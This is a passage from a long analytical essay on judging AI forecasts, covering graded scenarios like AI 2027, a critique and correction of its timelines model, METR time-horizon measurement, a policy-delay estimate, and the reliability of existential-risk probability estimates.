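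In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace of AI progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's, with 75 percent as its working figure. The rise from the earlier figure of 65 percent does not by itself show that progress had sped up, because the project had also changed the test. It had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. It had also begun to grade the speed-up from companies' internal AI systems separately from the speed-up from public ones. Measuring the change in pace would require grading both periods with the same list of predictions and the same method.

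The authors said their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI. They also counted much of the scenario's account of mid-2026 as a miss, because they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) gave a harsher verdict, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. AI could complete real tasks with 80 percent success only up to a length of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. By this measure, the original scenario overestimated the length of task AI can handle by a factor of more than 100.

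The scenario's figures were for tasks like those used by METR, an organisation that tests AI, and Naam acknowledges that its authors had warned of a gap between such tests and real work. Staff may also give harder tasks to better models, which would hold down the success rate as AI improves. Still, anyone who used the scenario to predict when AI could do research without people needed a forecast about real work, and Naam's data are closer to real work than a test with tidy, checkable answers.

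### Scale, target and partial credit

The size of a forecast's error depends on the scale used to measure it. Todd had not fully appreciated that, when progress is exponential, a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20. If a test score rises from 2 percent to 8, a forecast of 4 is closer than a forecast of 14 in percentage points, with an error of 4 against 6. On a logarithmic scale the forecast of 14 is closer, because it is too high by a factor of 1.75, while the forecast of 4 is too low by a factor of 2.

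The size of the error in the AI Digest survey's revenue forecast also depends on whether it is measured in dollars or doublings. Respondents expected revenue to rise by $11.3 billion, and it rose by $25.7 billion, 2.3 times as much. They expected 1.8 doublings, and there were 2.7, or 1.5 times as many. A firm that has to build data centres to meet the demand should use dollars, since its costs depend on how many machines it is short, while someone extending a growth trend should use doublings. Doublings work badly for test scores that are already high, because a score of 60 percent can't double.

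Grading also depends on whether a forecast gives the most likely year or the median. An arrival date usually has a long tail of late possibilities, which makes the median later than the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 20 percent in 2028, 15 percent in 2029 and 40 percent after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029. If the event arrives in 2028, it arrives a year later than the most likely year but a year earlier than the median.

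As Todd points out, *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors considered most likely, with superhuman coding arriving in March 2027. Lifland, one of those authors, had a median of 2030 at the time. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, superhuman coding would arrive in about March 2028. The same grade therefore makes progress look slow relative to the scenario but about two years fast relative to Lifland's median.

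Partial credit matters most for predictions without probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following year's edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48 percent if only full hits count, or 57 percent if each partial counts as half. The ten predictions from 2025 included two hits and five partials, so their success rate is 20 percent without partial credit and 45 percent with it. Those rates are 30 and 15 percentage points lower, respectively, than the year before.

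The State of AI Report gives its predictions partial credit when, for instance, the right event happens at the wrong size or the right trend comes from the wrong company. It rightly warns readers to be suspicious of these partial grades because they are self-assigned, but it publishes a reason for each verdict and does not edit old predictions. It gave itself no credit for being early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chip-makers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It marked the prediction a miss in 2019, although chips were central to American export controls by 2022. An investor with a ten-year horizon might reasonably give that prediction some credit, but a company setting next year's budget should not.

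Neither rate has a baseline, and the authors point out that someone who always predicted "nothing unusual" would score well. Their record by subject is a little more informative. With half credit, they scored 75 percent on companies' products and behaviour but 38 percent on both investment and geopolitics, though each of the last two groups had only four predictions.

### One surprise or a failing method

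So many forecasts may have been too low because everybody missed the same event. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would be too low on mathematics, programming, time horizons and revenue because of a single mistake. If a panel is calibrated, the chance that ten outcomes all land above its 75th percentiles is about one in a million when the outcomes are independent, but one in four when they depend entirely on one cause.

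Another explanation is that forecasters relied on how often such things had happened before, and that this method fails for AI. The reasons that LEAP's panellists gave for their forecasts offer some support. Many of those with low forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems argued that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anybody solves another within *t* years is

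$$1 - e^{-t/25}$$

From the time of the survey, that frequency implies a 9 percent chance by the end of 2027, 19 percent by 2030 and 46 percent by 2040. The median expert gave 10, 20 and 60 percent. The similarity may be a coincidence, since panellists with high forecasts mostly ignored past frequencies. But anyone who did use this frequency was relying on what mathematicians achieved without capable AI, which was a poor guide to what they would achieve with it.

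Some panellists also gave low forecasts because of the prize rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. They thought a date of 2027 was almost impossible however good AI became. They were forecasting official recognition, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that they were wrong.

Earlier contests make a single surprise a less likely explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters gave forecasts that were too low. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were also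 too low in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. If a panel were calibrated, the chance of outcomes landing above its 75th percentiles in three independent periods would be only 1 in 64. These periods are not fully independent, however, since both earlier contests, for example, used a mathematics test called MATH.

Open Philanthropy found in 2023 that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. Epoch AI suspects that respondents' forecasts for Cybench were too low partly because they did not extend its existing trend. Among methods that use past data, counting rare human achievements worked badly and extending recent trends worked better, though extending trends still gave revenue forecasts that were much too low.

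Further rounds of the same surveys could help decide between the explanations. If forecasters only missed one change of pace, their errors should shrink once they have seen it. Superforecasters seem to have noticed the change. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their expectations of AI's impact on society about twice as much as experts did. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030. If outcomes keep landing near the top of forecasters' ranges despite such updates, the method is more likely to be at fault.

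LEAP's panellists explain their reasoning in writing, so researchers could also compare forecasting methods directly. Before each question resolves, they could label each explanation as relying on past frequencies, a recent trend or something else, then compare the methods' scores on the same questions. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, the comparison should include areas where progress slows down, because otherwise always guessing higher would look like skill.

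### Ranking forecasters, updating timelines and informing policy

A fair ranking of forecasters needs full probability distributions for the same questions on the same date, because calibration can't be judged from a median alone. The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside his stated ranges. LEAP collects 25th and 75th percentiles, and if Todd's ranges ran between those percentiles, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of the five outcomes to fall inside. His two misses would then be no evidence that his ranges were too narrow, even though both forecasts were far too low. The ranking also needs some questions on which optimism about AI progress doesn't improve accuracy. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass all human workers by 2030 did no better than people who expected it later, perhaps because high forecasts did worse on several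 questions.

The pace multiplier is more useful than a ranking for updating a timeline, but it deserves limited weight. Kokotajlo calculated that fully automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60 percent. He moved his overall forecast only one month earlier in response to the grade, because three other methods had already given him similar dates.

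Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) is similarly cautious. In January 2026, the blog's author gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20 percent chance of doing each of five harder ones. By mid-August, AI had done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple computer game. It had arguably done one of the harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper, but was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. The author estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, but did not automatically raise the probability of more extreme events. Tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so fast progress on them may not mean fast progress on others.

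Policymakers need to know how often forecasts would have left them unprepared. The government testing laboratory described earlier plans around the date by which a new capability has a 10 percent chance of arriving. For AI help with a Millennium Prize problem, the median expert put that date at 2027, and it happened sooner. One early arrival is consistent with the forecast, since one in ten should come early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. For a laboratory that needs 18 months to build a new test, only the questions near the 24-month end would resolve late enough to show whether it could have been ready.

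## Judging an AI timelines model before its outcome is known

Someone who needs a forecast of an event many years away can't wait for tournaments to show whose forecasts are reliable, but can inspect the model behind the forecast. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal inspected the timelines model that the AI Futures Project had published with *AI 2027*. The errors that titotal and others found moved the model's main forecast by more than two years.

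### How the model arrived at a date

The model forecasts when a leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extrapolates METR's time horizons. The forecasters supply the current horizon at 80 percent success (15 minutes in early 2025), its doubling time (a median of 4.5 months), and the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland set that last figure at ten years of human work, and a co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, at a month and a half.

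If the doubling time $T_0$ stays constant, the horizon grows from $H_0$ to $H$ in

$$t = T_0 \log_2\frac{H}{H_0}$$

With 2,000 working hours in a year, reaching Jurkovic's threshold from 15 minutes takes about ten doublings, or 45 months. Reaching Lifland's takes just over 16 doublings, or 73 months.

The forecasters also gave 45 percent weight to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. In that case, *n* doublings take

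$$t = T_0\,\frac{1-0.9^n}{0.1}$$

This brings the two dates forward to 29 and 37 months. Under superexponential growth, thresholds that differ by a factor of 80 are reached only eight months apart, so the shape of the curve matters more than the definition of the goal.

The model then assumes that AI speeds up AI research, which brings every date forward. A computer repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from the forecasters' ranges, and the resulting dates form a probability distribution. With Lifland's inputs, its median was August 2027. The more complicated version, which estimated when AI would match top experts on RE-Bench and added time for further steps towards real-world coding, had a median of December 2028. Lifland's overall median was later, at 2030, mainly because it allowed for possible delays that neither version included.

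### Reasons for the curve

titotal's objections amount to four tests: whether there are good reasons for the equations, whether they fit past data, how the results respond to the assumptions, and whether the code does what its description says.

The reasons for superexponential growth were weak. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in August, then finishes the next model the following January and releases it in February. The models are finished a year apart but released six months apart, so progress looks faster than it is. The forecasters withdrew this argument.

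The AI Futures Project offered better arguments for superexponential growth in December 2025, in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power and research, growth must eventually become superexponential. The group also argued that long tasks depend heavily on planning and correcting mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another better than specialised knowledge does. It concluded that it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45 percent.

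The argument from infinity doesn't establish when growth starts to accelerate. If that happens only once AI can do a year's work, it won't bring Jurkovic's threshold any closer. Lifland tried to work out the timing by estimating how much harder some coding tasks are than others, before checking what the estimates would imply for the model. Comparing jumps in the range of hours with jumps in the range of weeks implied that each doubling was about 7 percent easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30 percent. Lifland says these figures suggest that the chosen curve accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones, though they are only one programmer's intuitions.

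titotal also objected to what happens further along the curve, where AI would go from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. The model counts AI's help with research separately, so that help can't be the cause. An AI safety researcher who commented on the project's response raised a different problem. This reader thought that superintelligence would probably require at least one more breakthrough, and no extrapolation of current progress can show how long that would take.

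### Fit to past data

METR's original graph had only 11 data points, and titotal showed that very different curves could pass for a fit if one accepted plausible reasons for ignoring some of them. These are the dates at which six such curves reach the two thresholds:

| Assumption about growth | A month and a half of work | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
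| The model's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them, and the forecasters agreed that many curves fit. The first two now look too fast. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. A month and a half of work is about 250 hours, and the model requires 80 percent success.

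titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was going about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had put AI's contribution at 3 to 30 percent. The cause was a bug. The code started with research at 1.1 times its normal speed and ended with 8.5 times, and it took the geometric mean of the two as the speed halfway, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above normal speed:

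$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

Fixing this bug alone moved the median nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the old data much better and the exponential curve fit worse. The forecasters attributed the better fit largely to luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. The better fit is therefore weak evidence for the superexponential curve. But the bug is a strong reason to run any such model backwards before relying on it, and doing so requires no new data.

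### Sensitivity to assumptions

The doublings on the superexponential curve never take more than $T_0/0.1$, or 45 months, in total, no matter how many are needed. If AI's starting horizon had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would have needed 36 more doublings. These would take 13 years under exponential growth, but under the model's superexponential growth they would delay reaching Lifland's threshold by only eight months. A Reddit user who ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond starting horizon found that the most common arrival date was still mid-2026.

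The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because each doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable. With that correction, a start at 15 nanoseconds delays the threshold by about 160 years. The correction makes the curve defensible, but it also means that nobody can safely change one input without changing another. For a realistic error, such as a true starting horizon of 7.5 minutes, the uncorrected formula gives a delay of less than a month and the corrected one gives five months.

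Other assumptions were harder to see. The forecasters had entered the starting horizon and the 10 percent speed-up per doubling as exact figures, though Lifland soon gave the speed-up a range. They also had to guess the highest score AI could ever reach on RE-Bench. They tried maximums from 1.75 to 2.25 and found that the choice made little difference. But the model estimated when AI would reach 1.5, and every maximum they tried was above that. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never have reached the required score. The forecast was much more sensitive to the assumption that AI would help with research. When titotal removed that help from the more complicated version, Lifland's median became four years later, so users should examine the evidence for that assumption first.

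### Code and description

The forecasters fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would match the best humans and described the method at length, but titotal found that their simulation did not use the result. The curve gave an 80 percent range from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland had instead entered a range of September 2025 to January 2031 by hand, and Jurkovic had entered August 2025 to November 2026. At first, titotal accused them of leaving these dates out of their description, then found them in a table and apologised. The forecasters said the curve had informed their judgement and edited the description to make this clearer.

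Judgement may well be better than a fitted curve for predicting AI timelines. Users still need to know which one produced the date, because they can test a curve against data but need a record of the forecaster's past forecasts to test judgement.

The published graph of time horizons had a similar problem, separate from the error that made it rise too fast. The simulation had not produced it. Its caption described doublings that got 15 percent easier each time, while the model used 10 percent. The project apologised but argued that the mistake had understated its case, because early results looked better against the model's real, lower trajectory. That is a reasonable point about the direction of the error, but people who compared new AI systems with the graph were wrong to think they were testing the model.

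### What the corrections changed

The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. It fixed everything they had found and made some smaller improvements of its own, which moved the median of the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

The forecasters still defend their core conclusion that 2027 was a plausible date, and 30 percent is enough to support it. They also say that large corrections are normal in a young field. In their example, correcting some inputs to an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson moved its median from around 2040 to around 2030. This is a fair defence of their competence, but it gives users little reason to rely on the dates. If one round of checking can move a median by two years or ten, users should expect the next round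 to move it again.

The project also defends the model as among the least bad available, and argues that publishing it let other people see the reasoning and improve on it. The critique is good evidence for the benefits of publishing, since nobody could have found the bug in a private hunch. But ranking the model among the least bad requires a baseline, and the obvious one is METR's plain exponential trend. Forecasters could score both on each new set of time horizons, but that would test only how well they predict the horizons, not whether ten years of work, or a month and a half, is the right threshold for a superhuman coder.

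### Acting on a flawed model

titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay written in reply, accepts much of the technical critique. Its author had set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the code, but thought titotal was too confident about the philosophical conclusions.

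The AI Futures Project argues that everyone has to rely on some AI timeline. A student who ignores AI when deciding whether to go to law school is in effect assuming that very capable AI is far off, while one who avoids all major commitments is assuming that it might be close. Claiming "extreme uncertainty" doesn't specify a timeline, since it could mean giving such AI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 1,000 years or taking seriously the short timelines of people who work at AI companies.

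This is right, but how far it supports the model depends on the decision. Suppose a government agency can spend $1 million on an emergency plan that would save $20 million if a superhuman coder arrived by the end of 2027. The plan is worth paying for if the chance of that is above 5 percent. The chance is high enough under the original estimate of 55 percent, the corrected estimate of 30 percent, and Lifland's estimate of above 10 percent for someone who rules out superexponential growth. The agency could therefore make this decision without the model, as long as it took short timelines seriously.

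Now suppose a law degree costs $200,000 and adds $400,000 to later earnings, unless AI takes over legal work first, in which case it adds nothing. The student should enrol if the chance of a takeover is below 50 percent. If the student uses the model's probability for 2027 as a stand-in for that chance, the original version is a reason to stay away and the corrected one is a reason to enrol. Here the figure matters, and the fact that inaction also rests on a guess doesn't make the figure any more accurate. (A superhuman coder is also a doubtful stand-in for an AI lawyer.)

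The project also compares its work to the war games that armies use to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. Like a scenario, a war game doesn't have to give a probability, so the comparison supports publishing a scenario more than it supports publishing a distribution of dates. The forecasters say they spent about 5 percent as much effort on the timelines model as on the scenario and used the model largely as a sanity check. Many readers, however, thought the scenario was based on the model.

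### The successor model

At the end of December 2025, the project replaced both versions with a single model. The new model drops RE-Bench, adds diminishing returns to research, and starts its simulation in 2012, so anyone can compare the simulated early years with what happened. A web page lets users change the inputs and see the results. These changes deal well with the complaints about past data and about code that didn't match its description.

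The forecasters kept the superexponential curve because they had found no better one that was similarly simple, but they made it gentler. In the median case, each doubling now takes 8 percent less time than the last, and by then they thought the current doubling time was 5.5 to 6 months. The limit on the total time, by the formula above, therefore rises from 45 months to about six years, not counting any help from AI. The objection to the curve's shape still applies, although the forecasters' written defence of it is now better.

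In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on a single trend by adding forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up those companies' work. Similar dates from several methods are reassuring only if one method can be wrong without the others being wrong too. But for each trend, the same few people have to judge what level would mean that coding is fully automated.

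### A measure that is getting harder to take

All of these models depend on an accurate time horizon, which METR estimates by giving AI systems tasks that people have also done and recording how long the people took. This worked well for tasks of minutes or hours. But to test whether AI can do a month and a half of work, METR would need people to spend about 250 hours on each task. Fifty such tasks with three people on each would take about 19 years of labour. A direct test of Lifland's ten-year threshold would be infeasible.

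Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks with checkable answers. At that rate ten doublings take three years, compared with nearly five at the rate the project assumed in December 2025. But they also tested models on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When AI models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automating AI research requires both kinds of ability, and a time horizon based on checkable tasks measures only the first.

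The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The *AI 2027* model started at 15 minutes, within the range where a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon a lot. This unevenness may explain some of the fast growth that the forecasters saw in early 2025, but not all of it, because horizons have kept doubling quickly well beyond 30 minutes.

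Naam adds that OpenAI's internal records show the horizon on real work growing much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is a more serious problem for a timelines model than a low starting point, which would delay the date by a fixed number of doublings if the gap between tests and real work stayed constant. A widening gap would mean that the forecasters had extended the wrong trend.

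### From a date to a policy

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei wanted a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company. The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the project's modelling to estimate the effects:

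| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all office work is |
| 60–90-day wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones |

The first result looks surprisingly small, but Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so a run that starts later can use better methods. There is another waiting period with each new model. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

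These figures project what a policy would change, so a good record of forecasting dates would not be enough to support them. A policy estimate is easier in one way, because an error in the current time horizon may move the dates with and without the delay by about the same amount, leaving the difference between them intact. But that difference depends heavily on how much progress comes from new training runs and how much from research that continues between them. A model can misjudge these shares and still predict the right date, just as the fishery model in Boettiger's simulations forecast the stock well and led to overfishing.

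Random variation also matters more. Suppose the simulated arrival dates have a standard deviation of three years, and a modeller wants to measure an average difference of 2.5 days to within about a day. Simulating each policy separately would take roughly 10 million runs of each. The modeller could instead run each simulated future twice, once with the delay and once without. If the differences within these pairs had a standard deviation of five days, about 100 pairs would be enough. Anyone who uses such an estimate therefore needs to know which method produced it.

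The estimate also depends on what would have happened without the policy. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins. It accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. But if the training run would have been late anyway, the policy caused less than six weeks of delay. The estimate also depends on how rivals react, since a company that did not wait could develop dangerous capabilities first.

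Finally, days of delay may be the wrong measure of success. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That describes the setback to Anthropic, which can be substantial even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, which Lifland's figure does not measure. The delay could be well worth it if the extra weeks cut the chance that someone steals the model from 10 percent to 5. But a delay that improved neither security nor alignment would have failed, even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by a month.

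Lifland's team favours a much longer slowdown, so a small estimate for Anthropic's measure helps its argument. This gives people who disagree with the team a good reason to try other inputs, though it isn't evidence of bias. AI companies could provide better evidence by looking at earlier training runs that started late and comparing the finished models with what they had expected from the original schedule. Amodei wants the law to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland agrees. Evaluators with that access could check both the planned dates and the companies' comparison.

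## Judging forecasts of AI risk that cannot be checked in time

Security and alignment matter so much because advanced AI might do irreversible harm, and people disagree widely about how likely that is. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. The Brier score can't settle who was closer. If no extinction occurs, the penalties are

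$$0.0038^2 \approx 0.00001 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.03^2 = 0.0009$$

If humanity survives, the experts would lose by less than a thousandth of a point, 78 years after they made the forecast. Survival would also be very weak evidence for the lower figure, favouring it by odds of only 1.03 to 1. If extinction occurs, the experts will have the better score, but no one will be alive to calculate it.

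### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate and long-run risk. Over four stages they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons, and the institute offered prizes for good ones. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

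| | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Months of argument hardly changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when any embarrassing result was far enough away. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

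By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to four AI results that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
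| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

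Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited these algorithms. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm.

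### What the near-zero correlation can show

The institute also checked whether accuracy on the 38 questions was correlated with people's views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore give no basis for choosing between 0.38 and 3 percent by trusting the more accurate forecasters.

But the correlation doesn't show that short-run skill is useless over long horizons. Suppose the true risk is 1 percent. The accurate forecasters all say about 1 percent, while half of the inaccurate ones say 0.1 percent and the other half say 10 percent. Skill carries over perfectly in this example, yet the ranking of risk estimates wouldn't correlate with accuracy, because the inaccurate forecasters miss equally often in both directions. The test was also weak, because thirty-eight questions on many subjects give a noisy measure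 of skill, and with 169 people, a true correlation of 0.1 would usually look like chance.

On the four AI results alone, the experts forecast more accurately, and AI experts also gave higher estimates of risk. This gives some reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how fast AI would improve, although a single surprise about the pace of progress could explain all four results. But different expectations about pace explain only part of the disagreement about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent, which still left a sixfold difference.

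### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. They don't object to academics or companies using them. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, has to give reasons those people could accept, and that a probability can't serve as such a reason unless it comes from a sound method.

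They find no such method. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to be used this way. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a catastrophic impact, because they have data on thousands of small ones and a physical theory that connects size with frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and in the tournament the 25th percentile of superforecasters' estimates and the 75th percentile of AI experts' estimates differed by a factor of at least 100.

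A good record might be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't be used to tell whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never reports a probability below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably telling which forecaster is better would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

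Those totals are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 80,000 questions would be enough for the Brier score, or about 800 if every event had a true chance below 1 percent. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. If 300 independent events each have a 1 percent chance of happening, as a forecaster claims, there is only a 5 percent chance that none of them happens. Graders can therefore test whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks in general. Narayanan and Kapoor's more serious objection is that skill at forecasting other rare events, such as bank failures or dam collapses, may not carry over to extinction by AI.

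They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. A reader can accept that principle about the use of state power without concluding that the risk is small.

### Replies to the argument

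*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, replies that policymakers will rely on some view of the risk anyway, and that words like "negligible" hide that view. Numbers also let people track how opinion changes. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Foreign Policy published an article saying that Russia probably wouldn't attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and Al Jazeera published one saying that it would not happen. Meanwhile, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent by 11 February. This is a good argument for publishing forecasts, but the Ukraine question resolved within three months, and nobody will find out that soon whether an estimate of extinction risk rose because of evidence or fashion.

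One reader told Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. They had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that claim also needs a method to support it. They recommend policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, which a single probability doesn't show. If people would certainly deflect an approaching asteroid, the forecast risk is close to zero, even though someone still has to deflect it. Climate scientists can at least describe a world without efforts to cut emissions, but it is much harder to describe AI development without safety work, because companies need their products to be controllable to sell them.

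Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who trusted these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', but the tournament's results a year later showed that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that the experts had done better on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had also considered forecasts of AI milestones more achievable than forecasts of extinction. Milestone forecasts are certainly easier to grade, but both groups did badly on these four milestones. titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that even good data on deaths from today's AI would be little help in judging the future technology that people worry about.

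Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number like 3 percent can't justify a costly policy by itself. But policymakers don't always have to know which forecast is right. If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 0.1 percent, it is worth its cost at both 0.38 and 3 percent. If it is worth its cost only above 1 percent, the decision depends on which forecast policymakers believe, and they need some other way to judge the forecasts.

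### Predicting what other forecasters will say

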